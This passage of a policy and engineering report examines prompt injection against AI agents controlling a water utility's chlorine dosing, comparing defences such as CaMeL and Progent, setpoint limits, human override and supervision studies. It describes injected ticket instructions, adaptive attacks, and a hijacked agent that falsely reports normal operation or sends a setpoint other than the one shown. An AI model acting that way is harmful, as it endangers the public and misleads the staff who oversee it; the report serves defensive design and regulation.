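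| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the tickets, and a model with tools handles the results as named variables without seeing their contents | Change the contents of a variable |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request after the model has acted on it | Depends on the rest of the design, since this pattern guards mainly against malicious text in the request |

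CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains the steps. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the labels to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

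Suppose the control room asks the chlorine agent to update the setpoint using today's tickets. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the tickets, has the quarantined model extract the size of the analyser's error, calculates a new setpoint and sends it to the SCADA system. A ticket with the hidden instruction "stop the reservoir pumps" has no effect, because the program contains no step that stops the pumps. But a ticket that gives a false analyser error still changes the calculation. The utility could prevent this with a policy that denies any setpoint derived from a ticket, but the agent could then no longer do its job.

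In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) consider tasks of this kind, in which untrusted text has to drive an action, the deepest open problem for such defences. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents. They also note that CaMeL does not try to stop an injection whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary that a person then acts on. An advisory agent protected by CaMeL could therefore still give the control room bad advice.

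CaMeL also reduces performance somewhat. In its developers' tests with OpenAI's o3 model on AgentDojo, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, the agent under attack completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL blocked every injection of the kinds it is meant to stop. Its developers also found side channels, in which an attacker learns private data indirectly, for example from whether the program stops with an error. These matter less to a water utility that is worried mainly about wrong settings.

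The o3 model is old by late 2026, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that the performance loss is likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But the loss might be larger outside the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on more realistic tasks, some of which include helpful instructions in the text that the agent reads. Nearly all the defences that scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled. Maintenance tickets are full of helpful instructions, so AgentDyn is probably closer to the utility's situation than AgentDojo. The evidence on security is more favourable. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adaptive attacks, found that some defences still gave protection, especially those that act on the whole system instead of the model alone.

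### Least privilege and isolation

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The more autonomous version of the chlorine agent needs to write one setpoint, but not to reprogram a PLC or create user accounts. Isolation adds barriers between the agent and other systems, so an attacker who controls the agent cannot use its computer to reach them.

The software also has to keep checking permissions while the agent runs. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an agent that sorts customer support tickets and relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of its components can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) sets four levels of permission for an assistant that writes PLC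 programs. At the lowest level, the assistant can only give advice in text. At the highest, code goes to the PLC, but only after an engineer confirms it.

Progent is a program that enforces least privilege by checking every tool call, including the values in it, against a set of rules. Its developers report that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on a sample of banking, messaging and office tasks. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step succeeded 2.6% of the time.

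The adaptive attack may have failed because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the injection less persuasive to the agent itself, and they tried only one type of adaptive attack. With Progent in this test, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Much of the extra work came from having a language model write and update the rules. An engineer could write the rules for a chlorine agent once, because its job is narrow and rarely changes.

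In the same experiment, no injection succeeded in the office-work tasks, even without a defence, while 58.3% succeeded in the messaging tasks. In one office task, the agent only had to read and summarise a calendar, and it ignored the injected text. The banking and messaging tasks required it to send money or post messages. This is weak evidence from one small model, but it suggests that an agent that takes actions may be easier to divert than one that only reports.

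Permissions do not stop an attacker from misusing an action the agent legitimately needs. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine for a system administrator, but together they are a ransomware attack. Likewise, an agent with permission to change only the chlorine setpoint can still set it to zero.

### Fixed limits on the setpoint

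The safety layer in Joo and Kim's air-drying plant avoids that last problem by comparing each command with fixed limits. It does not read tickets or judge the agent's reasons, so persuasive text cannot change its decisions.

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every action. Narisetty and colleagues list three classic requirements for one: every action must pass through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. The same requirements apply easily to a dosing limit. An attacker can bypass the limit if the agent's account can also write to the PLC by another route, and can change it if the agent can edit the file that contains the limits. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to go below a certain value meets none of the three requirements.

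Suppose the utility normally keeps chlorine at 1.0 milligram per litre and lets its agent choose any setpoint from 0.8 to 1.2, changing it by no more than 0.1 a day. An attacker with full control of the agent could lower the setpoint to 0.9 on the first day and 0.8 on the second, but no lower. The daily limit gives staff time to notice. The lower bound matters more, because without it the attacker could reach zero in ten days.

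The limits also prevent the agent from responding if the river becomes contaminated and the water suddenly needs 2 milligrams per litre. A person then has to make the change from an account without these limits.

Limiting the setpoint also does not fully limit the chlorine in the water, because the PLC relies on the analyser. If the analyser reads 0.3 milligrams per litre too high, a setpoint of 0.8 passes the safety layer but leaves only 0.5 in the water. The utility can guard against this with a second analyser or with regular samples tested by hand, so long as the agent cannot alter the results.

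Joo and Kim did not test their agents against attacks, so the case for fixed limits rests mainly on how the limits work. That case is fairly strong, because checking whether 0.3 is less than 0.8 gives the same answer however someone words a ticket. The more likely failures are ordinary engineering mistakes, such as a forgotten second route to the PLC or a limit set too wide.

### What happens after 300 attempts

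A low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts on the chlorine agent, each with a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. Each one fails with probability 0.99, so all 300 fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

If a better model cut the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would fall to 26%. An attacker who could make about 3,000 attempts would again have a 95% chance.

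Real attempts are not independent, and in published results repeated attacks succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. For Opus 5, 200 independent attempts per scenario at a 0.56% success rate would have broken about 27 of Shade's 40 scenarios, but Shade broke 13. The successes cluster in the weaker scenarios, so the formula that assumes independence overstates the danger for a typical one. It is more accurate for an attacker who can move between many targets. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, total successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with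 no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

A utility would probably notice three hundred suspicious tickets, but an attacker could practise on a private copy of the same open-weight model and send the utility only the attack that worked best. Shade used attacks on Opus 5 that it had learned on other models, which suggests that some of this practice would carry over to the utility's system.

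The dosing limit restricts what the attacker can do after hijacking the agent, but it does not make hijacking less likely, so the 95% is unchanged.

| Defence | Chance of at least one success in 300 attempts | Lowest setpoint the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 mg per litre |
| Better model (0.1% per attempt) | 26% | 0 mg per litre |
| Dosing limit | 95% | 0.8 mg per litre |
| Better model and dosing limit | 26% | 0.8 mg per litre |

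If the utility relies on the better model alone, an attacker has a one in four chance of being able to turn off the chlorine. With only the limit, an injection will almost certainly succeed, but the water will have just slightly less chlorine than usual, which would probably be harmless if the analyser is working and the engineers chose the lower bound well. The limit also remains useful if the attacker makes 30,000 attempts or has a much better model.

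### Three ways to word the duty

A legislator could require operators to prevent prompt injection, to use reasonable defences against it, or to ensure that a fully hijacked agent cannot cause a specified harm. These duties differ in whether operators can meet them and what inspectors could check.

David C's argument implies that no operator can promise to prevent injection while a language model reads outsiders' text. The companies that build the models do not promise it either. OpenAI's post about securing its Atlas browser calls prompt injection a long-term challenge and compares it to online scams. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A utility could comply with a mandate to prevent injection by cutting the agent off from tickets and bulletins, or by using software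 that does not read text at all. A legislator who wants either of these outcomes would do better to require it explicitly.

An inspector could prove a breach of this duty with one successful attack but could never prove compliance. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A determined tester could probably break most agents, so nearly every operator would be in breach, and penalties would fall on those that somebody happened to test or attack.

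Operators can meet a duty to use reasonable defences, and it can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to judge what is reasonable. An inspector can easily see that a utility has installed a detector and uses a recent model, but that is weak evidence of how well they work. In September 2025, a utility could have defended its choice of MetaSecAlign by citing a 2% attack success rate, but in October Nasr and colleagues published a figure of 96%.

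A regulator could make the duty more precise by requiring an adaptive test, with a set number of attempts and a maximum share of scenarios in which the attacker may succeed. It would also have to specify the attacker, because in 150 attempts weaker models break Gemini 4 Argon in almost no scenarios, while an equally capable model breaks it in 13%. The test would need updating whenever better attacking models appeared. Few water utilities could run such a test themselves. The rest could rely on the model developer's results, but those would not cover their own tools and tickets.

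The third duty can be met and checked if it specifies the harm. For the chlorine agent, it might forbid any command that would put the setpoint outside 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per litre, move it by more than 0.1 in a day, or reach any other equipment. An inspector could check this with a simple program that logs in with the agent's credentials, on a test system or during maintenance, and sends the forbidden commands. The test needs no injection or language model. It applies David C's question about what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the plant blocks every command, the result should hold until someone changes the configuration. The duty also covers the agent's own mistakes and false tickets that contain no instruction.

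But the wording only works for harms that a fixed control can prevent. "The agent cannot make anyone ill" would be too broad, since a faulty analyser could make a permitted setpoint unsafe. "The agent cannot set chlorine below 0.8" is easy to check, but somebody who understands the plant has to decide whether 0.8 is safe. An operator with a badly chosen limit could still pass the inspection. An inspector would also have to consider agents together. Each might stay within its own limits while one lowers the chlorine and another speeds up the flow, leaving less time for disinfection.

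An agent that only advises has no commands to block. If an attacker hijacks it, the harm depends on whether staff believe its advice. A dosing limit on the agent's account does not apply when an employee enters the setpoint. The utility could put wider limits on the staff's own accounts, but it would still need reasonable defences for the agent.

Fixed limits are harder to write when the safe action depends on changing conditions. In Xia's simulated power grid, the same request to export more solar power could be safe at one moment and push the voltage over its limit at another. A cap low enough to be safe at all times would waste much of the power. To meet the third duty without that loss, the operator would need a program outside the agent that reads the independent meters, calculates the effect on the voltage and blocks any request that would push it over the limit. An inspector would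 then have to check the calculation and the meters as well as the limit.

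## What human override means

Human override here means that a person can stop, reverse or replace an agent's action and take back control. Ewbank asks for documented override mechanisms, and lawmakers in Montana and California have drafted override clauses. Guidance and bills often fail to distinguish override from weaker kinds of human control. If the duty is loosely worded, an operator could claim to comply because somebody occasionally looks at a screen.

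Safety engineers also use "override" in a different sense. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* groups it with "bypass", "defeat" and "disable" as names for preventing a safety system from doing all or part of its job. A law requiring "human override" would therefore need to define the term, because an engineer at a chemical plant could otherwise read the requirement as a duty to install a switch that turns the safety system off.

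### Five forms of human control

| Form | What a person can do | Example with the chlorine agent | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | See what the agent is doing as it happens | A screen shows each new setpoint beside the measured chlorine | Changes nothing by itself |
| Prior approval | Accept or reject an action beforehand | The control-room operator releases a proposed setpoint | Does not correct a mistake that the person approved |
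| Interruption | Stop or reverse one action | The control-room operator puts the setpoint back to 1.0 | The agent may try again |
| Disconnection | Cut the agent off from the equipment | The control-room operator disables the agent's SCADA account | The agent's last setpoint may stay in force |
| Manual fallback | Run the process without the agent | Staff choose the setpoint, or dose by hand | Needs enough trained people |

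Only the last three are override in the strict sense.

To monitor an agent, staff need information that it cannot alter. If they rely on a shift summary that the agent writes, a hijacked agent can falsely report that all is well. CISA and its partners recommend recording the AI's actions under an identity distinct from any human or machine account, so that staff can tell whether the AI changed a setting. They also suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

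When a person must approve each change in advance, the software that holds the change must carry out exactly what the person saw. Otherwise the agent could display a setpoint of 0.9 and send 0.5. The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Leaving the chlorine setpoint alone is usually a reasonable default, but in other processes waiting could cause harm.

Staff need a way to interrupt the agent that it cannot block. If they can only type "stop" into its chat window, the model processes the message as more text and may not obey it. They need their own access to the SCADA system, or a switch wired to the equipment. Their commands also need priority, because an agent that checks the setpoint every minute could undo a correction a minute later. In Joo and Kim's air-drying plant, the safety layer checked whether a person had recently sent the plant a command before it passed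 on one from an agent.

To disconnect the agent, staff must be able to remove its permissions from outside, for example by closing the one gateway that carries its commands. They must also cancel any queued commands and block other agents working on its behalf. The PLC will still hold the last setpoint it received. If that was zero, the water will stay untreated, so the disconnection procedure must also restore a known good value.

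An agent is easier to disconnect if it has no standing access to the OT network. CISA and its partners prefer such designs, in which the network pushes data out to the AI. They also advise operators to agree with vendors on when AI features can be switched off, and to keep the ability to do so themselves. Some OT devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. A utility that bought one without such an agreement might be unable to turn off the AI and keep using the device.

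Manual fallback may mean conventional automation or work by hand. If operators distrust only the agent, they can choose the setpoint themselves and let the PLC maintain it. If they also distrust the PLC, somebody has to stand at the dosing pump with a test kit. This requires local controls that work without the network, written procedures and enough people on every shift who know them. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails. A utility that cut its night shift after installing the agent would have a weaker fallback even if all its manual controls still worked.

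### Process safety time

An override protects people only if somebody uses it soon enough. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines process safety time as the period between a failure in a process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A person can prevent the event only if

detection time + diagnosis time + action time < process safety time.

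Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent that controls chlorine dosing at a utility with no dosing limit, and changes the setpoint to zero. Water takes four hours to travel from the dosing pump through a storage tank to the first customers. If the hazardous event is the arrival of untreated water, the process safety time is 240 minutes.

The analyser raises a low-chlorine alarm after 20 minutes. The control-room operator spends 30 minutes having a sample tested to confirm the reading, then 20 minutes restoring the setpoint and switching customers to another tank. The switch is needed because restoring the setpoint does not treat water that has already passed the pump. The whole response takes 70 minutes, so the operator has plenty of time.

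Now suppose the analyser has frozen at 1.0 milligram per litre. No alarm sounds, and unless somebody notices the new setpoint on the screen, staff learn of the problem only from the next hand test, which they do every eight hours. Diagnosis and action still take 50 minutes, so the test has to come within 190 minutes of the attack for staff to act in time. If the attack is equally likely at any time between tests, the chance of that is 190/480, or about 40%. A quicker override would hardly help, but testing every three hours would cut the slowest response to 230 minutes, just inside the limit.

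A detection fault contributed to a disaster at Buncefield, a British oil depot. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes how a tank's level sensor failed, so staff never received the high-level alarm. A separate safety switch then failed to stop the flow into the tank, which overflowed, and an explosion followed.

Some processes are too fast for a person even when every instrument works. Suppose an agent at a district heating plant turns up the burner on a boiler, and the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute from its normal 8 bar towards the boiler's limit of 12 bar. When a quantity changes steadily, the time available is the remaining margin divided by the rate of change:

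(12 − 8) ÷ 1 = 4 minutes.

A boiler's pressure alarm sounds at 10 bar, two minutes after a fault. The control-room operator takes half a minute to notice the alarm, two minutes to understand it and one minute to cut the fuel. That is 5.5 minutes after the fault, and the boiler has been above its pressure limit for a minute and a half. A safety instrumented system that trips at 11 bar and takes five seconds to close the fuel valve does so almost a minute before the boiler reaches that limit.

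| | Chlorine, working analyser | Chlorine, frozen analyser | Boiler, person | Boiler, safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 min | Up to 480 min | 2.5 min | 3 min |
| Diagnosis | 30 min | 30 min | 2 min | None |
| Action | 20 min | 20 min | 1 min | 5 s |
| Total | 70 min | Up to 530 min | 5.5 min | 3 min 5 s |
| Process safety time | 240 min | 240 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| In time? | Yes | About 40% of the time | No | Yes |

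Three and a half minutes is probably too little time for a person to respond. Akintoye and Harrow cite industry guidance that staff need at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to an alarm on which safety depends. They simulated three faults in the design of a chemical plant: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and falling liquid in the same column. The compressor's alarm was set at 80°C and its limit was 120°C, but the temperature rose by more than 2 degrees a minute, leaving less than 20 minutes to respond. All three faults left well under the recommended minimum, and Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not protect effectively against any of them.

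CISA and its partners similarly note that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them. Prior approval avoids this when the agent makes a mistake, because the agent does not change the process while the person decides. It does not help if the process is already heading for trouble and the agent's proposal would fix it.

Even a person who has enough time may not use it well. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, says designers typically assume that staff will fail to take the correct action one time in ten.

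### The independence of safety systems

People are sometimes too slow to respond, so dangerous plants rely on safety instrumented systems. Engineers keep these systems independent of ordinary control, mainly so that they still work when ordinary control has failed. If one fault can disable both, the safety system adds little protection.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly a shared weakness reduces the benefit. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the main international standard for these systems, IEC 61511. In its first edition, IEC (2003) told designers not to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, which is about once in 11 years. Suppose the safety system fails on one occasion in 100 when the plant needs it. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,100 years. Now suppose 5%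 of control failures also disable the safety system. The chance that the safety system fails when needed becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

and the accident happens about once in 190 years. An attacker who could reach both systems would do worse than this, since he or she would disable them together on purpose.

The 2003 edition therefore required the ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the ordinary control system also met the standard. A new edition replaced it in 2016, but separation remains part of the standard. One reason for separation, according to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, is to keep changes to ordinary control functions or data from affecting the safety system.

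An AI agent should be on the ordinary control side of this boundary. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agent may need to read data from the safety system, and IEC allowed the two sides to exchange operating information if this did not compromise safety. But it should have no permission to change the safety system's program, trip limits or bypasses, and no access to the computer engineers use to change them.

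If the safety system shares a pressure sensor with ordinary control, an agent that can recalibrate the sensor can mislead the safety system without having any access to it. IEC allowed this sharing only after an analysis if the sensor's failure could itself create the danger. IEC also treated an alarm as part of the safety system if staff had to respond to it to keep the plant safe after certain faults. An agent that filters or ranks alarms should not be able to hide or demote such an alarm.

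Permission to trigger an emergency shutdown is risky even though it can only stop the plant, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could use it at will. The IEC required designers to state how many false trips a plant can tolerate, and a hijacked agent could easily exceed that number.

In 2017 attackers reached a Triconex safety controller at an industrial plant. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against good practice, and had left the controller's key in the position that allows reprogramming. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove such keys, lock them away and display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. A physical key also protects well against AI agents, because software cannot turn it.

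### Processes that are dangerous to stop

Stopping a process, the most obvious form of human override, is not always safe. Cutting the fuel to a boiler makes it safer, but cutting power to a chlorine pump sends untreated water to the tank unless the water flow stops too. HSE distinguishes between protection that isolates equipment or removes power and protection that requires continued action, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical to slow a reaction. A nuclear reactor needs the second kind because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and must be cooled.

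Engineers handle this by defining a safe state for each hazard. The IEC also required them to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, if several units reach their safe states by releasing material into the same emergency tank, they could overfill it. Staff could create the same problem by disconnecting a group of AI agents all at once, if every process then went to its own safe state.

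"Stop the agent" and "stop the process" therefore need separate controls. Stopping the chlorine agent might return the setpoint to 1.0 milligrams per litre and leave the PLC running. That setpoint would be too low on a day when the river is contaminated and the water needs 2 milligrams per litre. The operator has to choose a default that is safe in most conditions and make sure somebody checks it soon after the agent is stopped.

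### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when people have full power to override an automatic system but misunderstand the situation. On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the cooling system, then stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The staff believed the valve had closed.

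Emergency cooling started automatically at 1,000 gallons a minute. The staff cut it to less than 100 because they feared that the pressuriser, which controls the pressure, would fill with water. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff assumed that a high water level in the pressuriser meant the core was covered, but it was partly uncovered, and it overheated and partly melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but the commission estimated the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

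The commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the staff had not interfered with the emergency cooling. It also found that their training had left them unprepared. But they had time and direct control of the equipment, so the plant would have satisfied a law that merely required human override.

The Three Mile Island accident is a poor argument for taking people out of the control room. The emergency cooling could replace the lost water, but somebody still had to close a second valve to stop the leak. The President's Commission agreed that the staff turned a minor incident into a serious one by interfering with the emergency cooling, but thought that calling this "operator error" missed the fundamental causes. More than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. In 1977,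 staff at another plant, Davis-Besse, had also interfered with emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. The reactor's manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what their staff should do.

The chlorine example has a similar problem to the valve light. A screen that displays "setpoint restored to 1.0" shows only that the SCADA system has sent a command, not that the PLC accepted it, that the pump is running or that the water contains chlorine. An override needs an independent measurement of its result, and staff need to know which measurement to trust when two disagree.

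### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Some staff watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes. They had little time to respond. The attackers also locked staff out of their workstations and overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). So even if staff had recovered their workstations, they could not have closed the breakers remotely.

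The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours. Live monitoring and remote interruption had failed, but manual fallback worked because the breakers were undamaged, people could operate them locally, and the crews knew how. The crews also had much more time than in the boiler example, since most customers can manage without electricity for a few hours.

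SANS cautioned that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the companies were still operating the substations manually more than two months after the blackout. A water utility might find one person to dose chlorine by hand for a night, but doing so for two months would take a trained team and a rota. Operators that document their manual fallback should therefore state how long they can sustain it.

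### Attackers who use the override

The attackers in Ukraine caused the blackout through the control screens that people normally use, so the equipment received what looked like human commands. Attackers could misuse an AI agent's override in a similar way. The chlorine agent's account can't go below 0.8 milligrams per litre, but a staff account that can overrule the agent may be able to go to zero. An attacker with a stolen staff password would then have more power over the water than one who hijacked the agent. Attackers could also disconnect the agent when the plant depended on it, or fake a warning to persuade staff to disconnect it.

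SANS and E-ISAC, an organisation through which North American electricity companies share security information, suggest several ways to limit such an attack. Control software can require confirmation before it opens a breaker, and it can limit each workstation to part of the grid, such as the eastern breakers. Staff should also be able to pause all commands from computers they no longer trust and, in the worst case, disable remote control entirely and work by hand. These measures can make legitimate emergencies harder to handle. For example, the only person on duty during a storm might need to operate both the eastern and the western breakers.

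Physical controls avoid part of this trade-off because a remote attacker cannot operate them. IEC required most safety systems to have a manual means of activation, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the system's own computer. A similar switch could cut an agent's connection to the plant. Staff would have to be able to reach it within the process safety time, which may be difficult at an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away.

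### Limits on human override

Industry already limits what people can override. HSE describes interlocks, which block actions that could start a hazard, whether a person or a control system attempts them. Once a safety system had put a plant in a safe state, IEC required the system to keep it there until somebody performed a reset, unless the plant's safety specification provided otherwise. IEC also required designers to specify how staff would clear any bypass. In general, these rules make it easier to move a plant towards safety than away from it.

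The water utility could apply the same principle.

| What a person wants to do | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the agent and return to 1.0 mg per litre | Anyone trained and on shift may do it at once |
| Choose a setpoint from 0.8 to 1.2 | One control-room operator may do it |
| Raise the setpoint to 2.0 because of contamination | A second person confirms, and staff test the water by hand |
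| Stop dosing | One person may do it, but the tank's outlet closes automatically |
| Reconnect the agent | A supervisor decides after staff have found the cause |

The rule for stopping the pump shows why these limits need careful engineering. An interlock that kept the pump running whenever water was flowing would prevent an attacker from turning off the chlorine, but it would also prevent a worker from stopping a pump that was adding far too much. Closing the outlet solves both problems, but it also cuts off the supply, which could be worse than slightly under-treated water if a hospital or a fire crew depends on the tank.

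A lock on the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island would have prevented the damage to the core. But a sensible lock would have released once water safely covered the core, and the plant had no instrument to measure whether it did. The commission also found that the regulator had concentrated on large leaks and paid too little attention to small ones like this. A lock designed by the same people might have worked for a large leak but not for this one.

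An absolute block is therefore best kept for actions that engineers are confident are never safe. For other risky overrides, the operator could require a second person's agreement or let the override expire after a set time unless somebody renews it. Both would give staff a chance to notice a mistake and still let them act in unforeseen situations. They are less suitable when the process safety time is only a few minutes, since finding a second person could use up most of it.

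A law that gave people the final say over every automated decision would forbid ordinary interlocks and could make plants more dangerous. Legislators could avoid this by applying the override duty to the agent's actions and expressly excluding safety systems. They could also require the operator to define the safe state to reach after disconnection and to show that staff can reach it within the process safety time. If staff cannot do so, as with the boiler, the operator would need an automatic safeguard that the agent cannot change.

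## Whether people can supervise AI agents effectively

A human override protects a plant only if somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong and takes the correct action in time. According to HSE, designers typically assume that staff fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Experiments with AI agents have found much higher failure rates, in one case more than eight times in ten. Most of those experiments involved software rather than control rooms, but their results are consistent with decades of research on automation.

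### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered process plants and aircraft in which computers handled normal operation. Bainbridge observed that designers automated because they thought people were unreliable, yet left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators still had to monitor the automatic system and take over when something went wrong, and automation made them worse at both.

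Monitoring an automated system is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Making staff write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a dosing pump is wearing out, the PLC runs it faster, and the chlorine reading stays at 1.0 until the pump reaches its top speed.

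Plants rely on alarms, but a serious fault can set off too many at once, as it did at Three Mile Island. An AI system can add more alarms, and CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI increase the mental load on staff and distract them, which can lead to further mistakes.

Taking over from an AI agent requires skills that fade without use. An experienced person moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that someone who has only monitored for a long time may become a beginner again. The person taking over also needs a sense of what the plant has been doing. Staff who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. A utility that installs a dosing agent this year will have staff who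 used to choose the doses themselves, but in fifteen years it may have none.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students operate a flight simulator, some of them with a reliable but imperfect computer aid that announced events needing a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges but no aid. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

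People become less watchful when a machine performs well. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to supervise an automated engine monitor while they also steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel. The participants caught 82% of the monitor's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. An AI agent that has dosed chlorine correctly for a year is closer to the monitor with constant reliability.

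Prior approval may make supervision worse through anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences a later judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a control-room operator who reads "lower the setpoint to 0.9" starts from 0.9 when judging what the setpoint should be.

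### People who approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The agent asked for permission before it acted, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

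Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone responsible for a town's water. But real users of the product approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more informative. People may pay more attention to a large decision that comes up rarely, although they may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

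A person reviewing the commands that the checker allowed would have added little. The checker let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the checker's. An operator that multiplies the miss rates of its software and its staff could therefore overestimate its protection, because the same commands tend to get past both.

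More time and better tools help only somewhat. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

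Knowledge of the subject seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, so judging staff by how busy they look could easily reward the wrong people.

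Redesigning the interface may not help much either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

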